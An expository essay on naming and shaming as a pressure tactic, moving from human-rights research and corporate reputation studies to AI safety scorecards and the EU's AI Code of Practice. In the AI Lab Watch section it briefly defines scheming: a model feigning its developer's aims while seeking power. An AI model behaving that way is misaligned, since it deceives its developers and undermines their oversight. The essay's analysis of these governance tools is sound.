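# Naming and Shaming as Pressure on AI Developers

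## How public criticism is supposed to enforce a rule

Naming and shaming is the practice of publicly identifying an actor that falls short of a standard, so that criticism pushes it to comply. Human-rights organisations have used it against governments for decades, and regulators and campaigners use it against companies. It has recently spread to developers of advanced AI, through scorecards that grade them and lists of which ones have signed a given promise. It is one form of reputational enforcement, which means using the loss of others' good opinion to get a rule or promise kept, with or without legal penalties. The method appeals most to people who cannot compel compliance, since few courts can force a government to honour a human-rights treaty and a company that breaks a voluntary promise often breaks no law.

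The pressure has to pass through five steps:

1. There is a standard, such as a treaty, a law, an industry code or the target's own promise.
2. Somebody finds that the target has fallen short of it.
3. They publish the finding, with the target's name attached.
4. The news reaches an audience that can make the target pay in some way: voters, allied governments, customers, staff, investors.
5. The target responds.

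For torture, the UN Convention Against Torture sets the standard. Amnesty International, a human-rights organisation that runs publicity campaigns worldwide, might conclude that a country's police have tortured prisoners and issue a press release. Voters or friendly governments who read about it may withdraw their support. The government can then stop the torture, but it can also pass a law and carry on as before, hide the evidence, deny the accusation or publicly defy its critics. Only stopping the torture counts as compliance, though a new law can look much the same to outsiders.

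### What governments did after criticism

Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) is the first global statistical test of naming and shaming, covering 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. Hafner-Burton, a political scientist, measured criticism from three sources. For Amnesty, she used other scholars' count of the press releases and background reports on each country in each year, taken from more than 13,000 documents. Iran, for example, scored nineteen in 2000 for eight releases and eleven reports. For the news media, she averaged the number of articles on human-rights violations in *Newsweek* and *The Economist*. For the UN, she recorded whether its Commission on Human Rights had passed a resolution condemning the country that year. She also built an index of how many of the three sources had criticised a country, which she considered the most important measure.

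She compared these with two scales of abuse, where higher scores are worse. The political terror scale runs from 0 to 8 and covers killing, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment. Two other political scientists had coded it from the US State Department's yearly reports. The scale for abuse of political rights runs from 0 to 6 and comes from Freedom House, a US organisation that rates elections, pluralism and the working of government. The countries with the worst abuse were not always the ones criticised most. Of the eleven countries with the worst terror score in 2000, only China, Russia and Sierra Leone were among Amnesty's ten main targets, which also included the United Kingdom and the United States.

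Hafner-Burton then estimated whether criticism in one year was associated with more or less abuse in the next, after controlling for the country's earlier record, wealth, population, wars, treaty commitments and whether it was a democracy. The main results are weaker than the article's reputation suggests. Only one of the eight estimates (four measures of criticism, two kinds of abuse) is statistically significant, and it links heavier criticism from Amnesty to more terror the following year. That association is small. By the article's figures, a one-standard-deviation rise in Amnesty's output goes with an increase of about 0.03 points on the terror scale a year later. The political-rights estimates mostly point towards improvement, but none is significant.

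The article became well known for a pattern in her further tests. When she split terror into its parts, criticism from a wider range of sources was followed by more torture (p = 0.006) and more disappearances (p = 0.017). The result for killings was borderline in one version of the model (p = 0.051). Abuse of political rights, however, was about 0.07 points lower three years after the criticism (p = 0.045) and about as much lower after five (p = 0.055), while terror was 0.2 points higher after five years (p = 0.012). After ten years neither difference was significant. Democracies did no better than other countries after criticism, and countries that had ratified the relevant treaties sometimes did worse.

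Political rights often improved while killings and torture continued or rose, and Hafner-Burton offers two explanations. The first is limited capacity. A leader can hold an election or pass a statute fairly easily but may have little control over police officers, prison guards and armed groups. The second is strategic offsetting, in which a ruler grants an election to relieve foreign pressure, then uses terror to stop it from changing anything.

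Hafner-Burton illustrates each explanation with a Nigerian leader. General Sani Abacha, who seized power in 1993, faced dozens of reports from human-rights groups, hostile coverage abroad and repeated UN resolutions. He held local elections, made a few marginal legal changes and released a book and video titled *Not in Our Character* to rebut the bad press. Meanwhile, his government terrorised citizens to keep them from the polls. Olusegun Obasanjo, who won the presidency after Abacha's death, had some intention to reform. He opened inquiries into past abuses and dismissed senior officers, and Freedom House recorded dramatic gains in political rights. But he could not disarm the warring groups in the Niger Delta and elsewhere, and almost 1,000 people died within a few months. Hafner-Burton acknowledges that her statistics cannot distinguish between the two explanations. They also cannot rule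 out that terror would have been worse without the criticism.

Later work has cast serious doubt on strategic offsetting. In *Testing for Negative Spillovers*, Strezhnev, Kelley and Simmons (2020) reran the analysis of Amnesty's criticism, using the same period for both outcomes, political rights and terror. They also restored country-years that had been dropped because population figures were missing, which raised the number of observations from 1,828 to 2,173. They found no significant effect on political rights. The effect on terror was also no longer significant in Hafner-Burton's own specification, which controls for three years of past terror, and was significant only when they controlled for a single year. They also object on logical grounds. Offsetting means that a government makes an improvement and then cancels it with abuse elsewhere, so without a detectable improvement there is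 nothing to cancel. Even two solid correlations, in separate models, would not show that one change caused the other. They also suspect that organisations criticise governments whose conduct is already getting worse, in which case some of the later abuse would have happened without the criticism.

After that replication, the contrast between reform on paper and conduct in the prisons is better treated as a possibility supported by good case histories than as an established average effect. *Get the word out* (2024), an article in the *Journal of Peace Research*, argues that studies have in effect tested whether campaigns reduce abuse already under way, and so have missed cases that would support the advocates, namely governments that never started because they feared exposure. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Naming and shaming*, a review of 23 reports on mass atrocities and closely related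 harms, found mixed results and only limited evidence about which factors affect the outcome.

### Who does the criticising, and how

Amanda Murdie and David Davis studied about 130 states between 1992 and 2004, using Reuters reports to record each time a human-rights organisation criticised a government or made a demand of it. They write in *Shaming and blaming*, their summary for OpenGlobalRights, that such criticism did not improve a government's record on its own. It did when many rights groups were also working inside the country, or when other states, intergovernmental bodies or outside individuals joined in. Outside pressure mattered most, and could succeed even where there were no local groups. On this account, the audience for a press release includes whoever has leverage over the target, as well as the target itself.

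*The Path of the Boomerang* (Allendoerfer, Murdie and Welch, 2020) found that campaigns improved human rights overall, but that the leverage they prompted powerful third parties to use, through sanctions or military intervention, undid part of the gain.

The political scientist Rochelle Terman argues that the effect of criticism depends on the relationship between critic and target. A government has more to lose by ignoring an ally's criticism, and finds it harder to dismiss because the ally is risking something by speaking, whereas a rival's criticism looks like an attempt to gain political advantage. In an interview with UChicago News, Terman added that foreign shaming tends to raise nationalist feeling, so leaders gain support at home by defying it. Allies, however, prefer to keep quiet, and Terman concludes in an essay for Public Seminar that shaming is most common where it is least likely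 to work. Terman and Voeten (2018) found evidence that the relationship matters in the UN's Universal Periodic Review, in which states assess one another. Governments accepted recommendations from strategic partners more often than substantially identical ones from other states. However, a government can accept a recommendation without changing how its police behave.

Snyder (2019), in *Backlash against human rights shaming*, is more pessimistic. He reserves the word shaming for emotionally charged criticism that denounces or humiliates, and places factual reporting and numerical ratings at the milder end of the same scale. He argues that people tend to hear denunciation from outsiders as contempt for their group. Local elites can then use the insult to recruit followers, and if the resistance becomes established in movements and institutions, the critics end up further from their goal than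 when they began. His case draws heavily on psychology and sociology, and much of it depends on national or religious pride, which companies can appeal to only weakly. He thinks shaming is least likely to backfire when critics address particular conduct that the target can change, speak from inside the target's own group, avoid challenging widely shared attitudes, and press the wrongdoer's associates as well as the wrongdoer. These conditions apply more easily to companies than the rest of his argument does.

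### Companies, and the ladder of penalties

Public criticism can threaten managers' careers and professional standing. *Impact of Publicity on Corporate Offenders* (Fisse and Braithwaite, 1983) draws mainly on interviews at 17 transnational corporations that had gone through publicity crises after allegations of harmful conduct. Only a few of the crises had any financial impact, but executives still described them as damaging, citing lost prestige for the company and themselves, falling morale, distraction from ordinary business and humiliation in the witness box. Every case led to some worthwhile reform, even though only five led to criminal convictions. Many of the companies, however, made piecemeal changes when a thorough overhaul was possible.

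This evidence is encouraging but limited. All 17 companies had suffered a crisis, so the study cannot show how often bad publicity has no effect, and executives have reasons to describe themselves as chastened. Fisse and Braithwaite proposed giving courts power over publicity rather than leaving it to newspapers. As part of a sentence, a court could order that details of the offence be published, and could require the convicted company to disclose what it had reorganised and whom it had disciplined. Requiring disclosure addresses a weakness of ordinary publicity, since journalists usually hear about the scandal but seldom about whether the company really fixed the problem.

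Braithwaite, a criminologist, later worked with the legal scholar Ian Ayres to place such pressures in a larger scheme. In their 1992 book, *Responsive Regulation*, they argue that regulators should begin with persuasion and escalate only when a firm does not cooperate. They drew the responses as an enforcement pyramid. At the base, an inspector explains the rule and asks the firm to follow it. If nothing changes, the regulator sends a formal warning, then seeks a civil penalty, then prosecutes, then suspends the firm's licence, and finally revokes it. When the firm starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down the pyramid.

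Persuasion forms the wide base of the enforcement pyramid because most cases should end there. It takes few resources, and punishing a firm that was willing to comply breeds resentment. But persuasion depends on the possibility of tougher penalties, which is part of why managers listen to the inspector.

Publicity has no fixed place in that sequence. A regulator's threat to name a firm fits naturally between the private warning and the fine. Court-ordered publicity is a criminal sentence and belongs much higher. For a critic outside government, who cannot fine a firm or revoke its licence, publicity is often the strongest sanction available. Once a firm has been through one round of bad headlines and found them bearable, it has seen the worst such a critic can do, and the critic's polite requests lose some of their force.

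The way a critic shames also matters. In *Crime, Shame and Reintegration* (1989), Braithwaite distinguished reintegrative from stigmatising shaming. Reintegrative shaming condemns the act but still treats the offender as a member of the community, and it ends with a gesture of acceptance once the offender has made amends. Stigmatising shaming labels the offender as bad and offers no way back. Braithwaite expected stigma to make things worse, because people rejected by respectable society seek approval from others in the same position. A critic taking the reintegrative approach to a firm identifies the duty it missed, explains how to put that right, and acknowledges the repair as publicly as the failure. If a critic will call the company rotten whatever it does, management has no reputational reason to change. Snyder's advice to criticise conduct rather than character is similar, though it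 came from work on a different subject.

### Who makes a firm pay

Executives care about prestige, but a firm's owners also watch its value, and the effect of bad news on that value depends on whom the firm has harmed. The finance economist Jonathan Karpoff reviewed the evidence in a 2012 handbook chapter, "Does Reputation Work to Discipline Corporate Misconduct?". He concluded that firms lose the most reputation when they harm people who deal with them directly, such as customers, employees, investors and suppliers, and lose little when they harm third parties.

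Researchers usually estimate the damage to a firm's reputation from the fall in its share value when news of the misconduct breaks. They subtract the fines and settlements that investors expect and, in cases of accounting fraud, the amount by which false figures had inflated the price. The remainder is their estimate of the future income the firm will lose because customers, suppliers and investors will demand better terms or go elsewhere.

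For accounting fraud, the reputational loss is very large. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, found that firms lost 38% of their market value on average when their misconduct came to light. About a quarter of that loss corrected an inflated share price, 8.8% reflected expected legal penalties, and the other two thirds was reputational. The reputational loss alone was therefore roughly a quarter of the firm's market value.

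Later, separate studies of financial misconduct and pollution support Karpoff's distinction between harm to counterparties and harm to third parties. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017) examined penalties imposed by financial regulators in the United Kingdom, a good setting because the regulator announces the misconduct and the full penalty together. Reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines, but they appeared only when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors rather than third parties. Victims of pollution, by contrast, often have no dealings with the polluter. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that firms that broke environmental laws lost market value, but only by about the amount of their legal penalties, so little of the loss could be attributed to reputation. *Reputational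 penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) reproduced that result with the original data and with more recent cases.

A customer whom a firm has cheated expects it to cheat again, and so leaves or asks for a lower price out of self-interest, even with no wish to punish the firm. Someone living downstream of a polluting factory has no contract with it to withdraw. The factory's customers may disapprove, but switching suppliers is inconvenient or expensive for them and mostly benefits strangers. This is consistent with Fisse and Braithwaite's finding that executives minded disgrace even when it cost the company nothing, because an executive's humiliation affects the share price only if investors think it will affect profits.

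A firm whose carelessness endangers people who neither buy from it nor work for it will face little penalty from the market, so the pressure has to come from the law or from the discomfort of its own staff. An AI developer that leaks its customers' files can expect to lose customers, but one that skips a test of whether its model could help someone attack a city mostly endangers outsiders. Those who do business with the developer might still react if they see the skipped test as a sign of how it treats its obligations in general, or if they expect regulators to step in. Employees are a special case because they deal with the firm directly and may also care about what it does to strangers.

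### The price of giving in

Farm-animal campaigners have faced the same obstacle and often won. Hens are clearly third parties to a contract between a restaurant chain and its egg supplier. Advocates secured about 3,000 new corporate policies on animal welfare in a decade, according to one of the movement's main funders. Of the companies whose promised deadline to stop using eggs from caged hens had passed, 88% had stopped. Some groups advise companies in private, while others use petitions, protests and bad publicity against those that refuse.

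One explanation from inside the movement is a simple comparison. A company gives in when

expected cost of resisting the campaign ≥ expected cost of conceding.

Since the company will not lose money in the market over its treatment of hens, the campaign has to create the pressure itself. The pressure does not need to be enormous, because a food company can concede by changing suppliers within weeks or months and paying perhaps 10 to 20% more for one ingredient. The rule is a campaigner's generalisation from experience, not backed by statistical analysis, and it leaves out managers who come to agree with the campaigners. But it explains a good deal, including why years of bad publicity have done little to slow oil sales.

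It is doubtful that this gives any hope for AI. A developer may lose its place in a race if a safeguard delays its model, and if it believes that the leader will take most of a vast market, there is no obvious limit to what it could lose by conceding. But a company that fears losing two months to a competitor should also fear a campaign that delays it by two months through distracted managers, departing staff or a nervous business partner. Larger stakes increase both the loss from conceding and the loss from a campaign, and nobody has shown which grows faster.

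Campaigners also need a demand that outsiders can check, such as "cage-free", which has a definition and certifiers. Food companies have readily promised that they care about animal welfare in general but have been much slower to sign anything specific. When campaigners wanted slower-growing chickens but did not yet know which breeds were best, they had companies promise to use whichever breeds a named certifier later approved. When people began proposing similar campaigns against AI companies in 2023, they had few demands that precise and no certifier with comparable standing.

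Whether a developer gives in to public criticism probably depends on the demand. Publishing a safety document has a small, predictable cost, like changing egg suppliers, so moderate pressure might be enough. Holding back a profitable model while competitors release theirs is far more expensive, so the campaign would have to cost the developer correspondingly more.

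## How the scorecards grade AI developers

Three scorecards have tried to show the public which AI developers take safety seriously. A scorecard is a published comparison that grades named companies against the same criteria. It covers the first three steps of naming and shaming, from setting a standard to publishing the names. The broadest is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, rates companies' written safety policies. Zach Stein-Perlman, working largely alone, ran a website called AI Lab Watch until September 2025. All three rank Anthropic first, though no company does well by their standards. They disagree more about the other companies, mainly because they measure different things.

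### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The July 2026 edition of its Index, the fourth, covers nine companies. The Institute chose them mostly for the strength of their models on a public leaderboard, but made sure to include North America, Europe and Asia. It compares them on 37 indicators in six domains:

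- **Risk assessment** (6 indicators): whether the company tests its models for dangerous abilities, and lets outsiders test them before release.
- **Current harms** (9): scores on safety benchmarks, user privacy, reported incidents and military use.
- **Safety frameworks** (4): the quality of the company's safety framework, its published policy on how it will identify and manage severe risks from its most capable models.
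- **Existential safety** (4): plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- **Governance and accountability** (4): legal structure and the treatment of whistleblowers.
- **Information sharing** (10): openness about how models are meant to behave, incident reporting, lobbying, and voluntary promises such as the EU's Code of Practice.

The Institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026. Most of it was public: technical reports on models, research papers, company policies, interviews, benchmark results and news coverage. They also emailed the companies a 35-question survey about matters firms seldom disclose, such as their whistleblowing procedures. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

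Seven outside reviewers then read the evidence, sorted by indicator. They include Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford. Each reviewer graded only the domains in their own field, and gave each company one letter per domain. Reviewers grade against an absolute standard, so in principle every company could earn an A. The indicators within a domain have no fixed weights, so a reviewer can give a company's treatment of actual whistleblowers more weight than its whistleblowing policy.

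To combine the grades, the Institute converts letters into numbers on the American grade-point scale, where a B is 3.0, a B+ 3.3 and a B- 2.7. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores. Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the overall score, whether it has four indicators or ten.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
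|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
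| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Anyone who tries to reproduce the overall scores from the letters will get a slightly different answer. Anthropic's six letters give

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 2.55,

but its published score is 2.66. The Institute averages the reviewers' scores first and assigns letters afterwards, and the letters appear to round down. A domain average of 2.6 would appear as a C+ (2.3), although it is closer to a B- (2.7). For all nine companies, the letters average out lower than the published score.

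Rounding also makes some changes look larger than they are. OpenAI's 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the table lists it as a C, although C+ still appears in one sentence of the Institute's report. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, gave OpenAI 2.31 and a C+. Its grade fell over a difference of 0.03 points, which a few reviewers could produce by each lowering one domain grade by one step. The numerical scores are a better guide than the letters, but small differences between them mean little, so Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba Cloud should count as a tie.

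Existential safety is the weakest domain, with no grade above D+. The reviewers complained that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their commitments to pause developing or deploying a model if it reaches a stated danger threshold. They also noted that no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship models under review. Such trials are controlled experiments that measure how much a model improves people's ability to cause harm.

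The Institute is not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that it has long pushed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, which is closer to a political position than a safety practice. A less worried panel would probably have given higher marks for existential safety, though the companies' ranking might not have changed much. The Institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed.

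Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the approach penalises open models, which customers can download, modify and fit with their own controls. This objection is fair for at least one indicator, which measures whether a developer prevents others from training the safeguards out of its model. A company can do little to prevent that once it has given the model away. But openness does not explain why Mistral has not published the safety framework it promised in 2024, or why it did not answer the survey.

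### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI examines only the safety frameworks, but in far more detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve that companies had published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. It scored each one on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each of the 780 scores came with supporting quotations, reasons and a suggestion for improvement.

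A score of 0% means a framework contains nothing on a practice, 25% that it covers the practice in part, 50% that it has a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% that its approach is exemplary. Firm promises score higher than vague ones, so "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analysing them (including how much risk the company will accept), treating them with safeguards, and governance.

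Within each group, the researchers weighted the criteria by how important they thought each one was. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), a score sheet from the July 2025 Index that follows SaferAI's scheme, shows how these weights affect a developer's score. Anthropic scored 50% for covering the risks known from the research literature and 10% for justifying the ones it left out. Those two criteria have equal weight, so Anthropic scored 30% for classifying known risks. That item makes up 40% of risk identification, which makes up 25% of the total, so it added 3 percentage points to Anthropic's overall score (0.30 × 0.40 × 0.25).

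In the March 2026 version of the SaferAI paper, overall scores run from 34% to 8%, with a median of 18%. These are the five highest, with the median and the score for a hypothetical company that copied the best practice on every criterion:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 | Meta | Google DeepMind | Median of all twelve | Every peer's best practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 24% | 21% | 20% | 18% | 51% |
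| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 17% | 23% | 22% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 21% | 28% | 18% | 27% | 21% | 17% | 28% |
| Treating risks | 41% | 38% | 24% | 20% | 27% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 38% | 15% | 11% | 20% | 75% |

Microsoft and Amazon scored 18%, xAI and NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. Anthropic's figures refer to its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

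The 51% is probably the most useful number in the study. Every practice behind it already appears in some AI developer's framework, so it is harder for a company to dismiss as unrealistic than a comparison with nuclear power. The gap is widest in governance, where most of the missing practices need no scientific breakthrough. Only Anthropic, for example, documents anything like an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve companies score zero on internal audit. In risk analysis, even the best practices combined score only 28%, so companies have much less to learn from one another.

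The ranking is sensitive to the weights. If governance were left out and the other three groups counted equally, OpenAI would lead with about 33% to Anthropic's 29%, and G42, an Emirati company, would fall from third place to fifth. G42's high position deserves some caution anyway, because SaferAI helped write the company's framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and readers who suspect favouritism can check the published reasons for each score, though they cannot do the same for the Index reviewers' individual grades.

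### AI Lab Watch

Stein-Perlman graded seven companies in seven categories. He gave risk assessment 27% of the weight, preventing scheming 21%, boosting safety research 14%, preventing misuse 12%, preparing for extreme security threats 12%, sharing information about risks 8% and planning 6%. Scheming means a model pretends to have the aims its developer wants while working to gain power. Stein-Perlman gave preventing scheming nearly twice the weight of preventing misuse by people, which shows his own priorities fairly clearly.

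In July 2025 the scores were 27% for Anthropic, 21% for Google DeepMind, 17% for OpenAI, 5% for Meta, 3% each for xAI and Microsoft, and 1% for DeepSeek. Around 21 of Anthropic's 27 points came from risk assessment and from publishing or supporting safety research. No company got more than 8% on scheming, and Anthropic got 3%.

According to a note on the site, Stein-Perlman endorsed "the words more than the numbers", and the scores on particular criteria and the weights were largely judgement calls. When he announced a rebuilt version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, readers asked why he displayed so many figures that he did not feel great about, and one asked what a score of 100% or 37% would mean. He replied that the numbers conveyed real information and were much better than any existing substitute.

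The category weights matter less than the choice of categories and the scores within them. With equal weights for all seven categories, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would still have ranked in that order, with scores of about 26%, 20% and 15%.

The site was never meant for a mass audience. In a 2024 discussion under *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, someone suggested a simplified version that people could share widely. Stein-Perlman answered that it would be costly and imperfect, and that he expected someone else to make one soon. In September 2025 he announced, without giving a reason, that he was no longer maintaining the site and might return to it or hand it over. The scores are now more than a year out of date, so they don't reward developers that have since improved or penalize those that have got worse.

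### Documents and conduct

Meta's standing depends heavily on what a scorecard counts. SaferAI scores it one point above Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch scored it 16 points below, and the Index also places it well below. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments on modelling threats and monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other two scorecards also give credit for research and testing, where Google DeepMind does more. SaferAI's result therefore compares the companies' promises and is not evidence that Meta is the safer company.

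A company can score well for a promise it doesn't keep. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits, although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. They take frameworks at face value, so they cannot mark a company down for breaking its commitments. They also check whether a process exists, not how good it is, so a company could earn credit for setting a danger threshold that is far too high to catch anything.

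SaferAI accepted this limitation deliberately. Its 2024 ratings also used research papers and model reports, but large companies publish more of these, which could have favoured them. Frameworks are also supposed to be lasting commitments, whereas a research paper may describe an experiment the company has since dropped.

The Index does more to grade conduct. Meta's written whistleblowing policy looked reasonable, but the reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent. They also criticised xAI over reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to produce sexualised images of minors. Scorecards can use such evidence only if a journalist, a court or a whistleblower makes it public, and the rest of their evidence comes from the companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify company claims and has to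 assume that official reports are true.

This gives companies some control over their own grades, although disclosure can also draw criticism. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external testing relates to its own staff's use of new models. The reviewers criticised it because outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad internal use. Companies that disclosed nothing about this avoided that criticism. OpenAI still came top in risk assessment, so its openness does not seem to have hurt it overall.

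Scorecard makers also have to decide how to grade companies on what they don't disclose. Some Index reviewers found little to evaluate in the whistleblowing records of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation there. The same problem arises with the security of model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. The Institute leaves out spending on this security because companies rarely disclose it. AI Lab Watch included security preparations and gave every company between 0% and 5%. Those scores may have been deserved, since the standard was protection against the world's best-resourced hackers, but an outsider would struggle to tell a company with poor security from one that discloses little about it.

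Chinese developers are also hard to grade, because Chinese regulation leaves less room for the voluntary policies that American companies publish. The Institute now gives its reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules, which should make the comparison fairer, but DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud still have no safety frameworks to grade.

### When everyone gets a bad mark

The best company in the Index has a C+, the best framework scores 34% and the leader on AI Lab Watch had 27%. Such low marks may weaken the pressure, because an executive can tell the board that every developer scores poorly. Developers also get little reward for improving if a year of hard work only raises a C to a C+.

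Stelling and colleagues reply that they deliberately chose a demanding standard because regulators and investors may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries. They add that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The companies are also easier to tell apart than the objection implies. Index scores range from 0.33 to 2.66, a gap wide enough for a customer or job applicant to notice. The low top scores are mainly a problem for the leading companies, which are ahead of their competitors but still far from a good grade.

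Alongside its grades, the Institute lists recent progress for six of the nine companies and recommendations for all of them. For instance, it recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. A recommendation like this is much closer than a letter grade to the checkable demands that worked for animal-welfare campaigners. Acknowledging progress also fits Braithwaite's advice to recognise repair as well as failure.

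By the definition used here, the Index is a mild form of naming and shaming, because it publishes company names beside failing grades to make the companies improve. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who leads the Institute, told IEEE Spectrum in December 2024 that "the purpose of this is not to shame anybody", in an interview quoted in a forum post titled *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. He said the aim was to give companies an incentive to improve, and hoped that executives would treat the Index as universities treat the *U.S. News* rankings, which they may dislike but still want to climb. His language was harsher when the July 2026 edition came out, and Axios quoted him as saying that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff".

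Tegmark also uses bad grades to argue for regulation. In *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review*, the Future of Life Institute's press release for the July 2025 edition, he said the findings showed that self-regulation was not working and that only legally binding standards would. In *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, an October 2024 TIME article, SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, likewise described his ratings as a stopgap until governments do their own assessments. Uniformly low grades may do little to make companies compete with one another, but they help people who are arguing for a law.

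### Three scorecards, shared evidence

The three scorecards that rank Anthropic first share some of their evidence, so their results are not three separate confirmations. The Institute takes the four indicators in its safety-frameworks domain from SaferAI, which also supplied the evidence behind its own ratings. For the existential-safety domain, the Institute used AI Lab Watch's tracking of technical safety research and added more recent work. SaferAI also cites AI Lab Watch in its criticism of xAI.

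This borrowing has a limited effect because the Index reviewers do their own scoring and the safety-frameworks domain is only a sixth of the total. Anthropic also leads or ties for the lead in every other domain, by the published letter grades. More seriously, all three projects rely heavily on what companies choose to publish. If a developer overstated its safety work and nobody inside contradicted it, all three could make the same mistake.

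## Public promises and lists of who has signed

Since 2023 governments have persuaded AI developers to accept several sets of voluntary commitments, and have published the names of those that agreed. A developer can answer a poor scorecard grade by saying that the critics chose the wrong standard, but that defence is weaker when they quote a promise it made itself.

A signatory list publicly records which companies have accepted a voluntary commitment, so anyone can notice that a well-known developer is missing and ask why. The commitment also gives critics a text to hold the signers to. It is hard to get both benefits from one document, because a more detailed text is more useful to critics but makes companies less likely to sign.

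### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary way for them to show that they are meeting those duties. Its transparency chapter includes a form for documenting a model, and its copyright chapter helps providers write the copyright policy that the Act requires. Both chapters apply to every provider. The third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Stelling and colleagues explain that signing commits those companies to giving a safety framework that meets set criteria to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

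Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice on 18 July 2025. Kroet, in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, quotes Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global affairs, as saying that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". Kaplan said Meta refused because the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and some of its measures went far beyond the AI Act. He also sided with European companies that had complained about the rules, saying the rules would slow the development of advanced AI in Europe and hold back businesses that build on it.

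Two weeks later the Commission announced the first 26 signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral (Kroet, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It objected that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far.

Google's complaint was similar to Meta's. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google said it was still concerned that the Act and the Code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe, but it signed anyway. Meta's objections therefore don't fully explain its refusal to sign.

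The list on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page has since shrunk to 21 names, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter. Meta is still missing, as are the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Meta signed an EU code on AI-generated content in July 2026, but PPC Land, a marketing news site, notes that this is not the code it had refused to sign.

An earlier version of the European Commission's page had 28 names. Eight, all small organisations such as Lawise and Humane Technology, are no longer listed, and one new signatory, AI Studio Delta, has joined. Signatories may withdraw at any time. The page doesn't record departures or the reasons for them, so a reader has to find an old copy to discover that anyone has left. If the Commission recorded departures, quitting would be as visible as refusing to sign.

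The number of signatories is also a poor measure of the Code's reach. Most of the serious safety duties apply to a handful of developers, so a small software company that signs the safety chapter but builds none of the models it covers has promised very little.

### What a signature buys

Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, which should reduce their paperwork and give them more legal certainty. In its guidance for companies, the European Commission says that it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code, and that their openness will earn them more trust. It also promised that if an early signatory had not put every measure in place immediately after signing, the AI Office would treat it as acting in good faith and help it catch up.

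A company that refuses to sign the Code still has to obey the Act. It must report the measures it has taken and explain why they are sufficient, for instance by comparing them with the Code and accounting for the gaps. The AI Office may also ask for more information and more access to its models throughout each model's life, because the Office knows less about how the company works. xAI loses the simpler route only for transparency and copyright.

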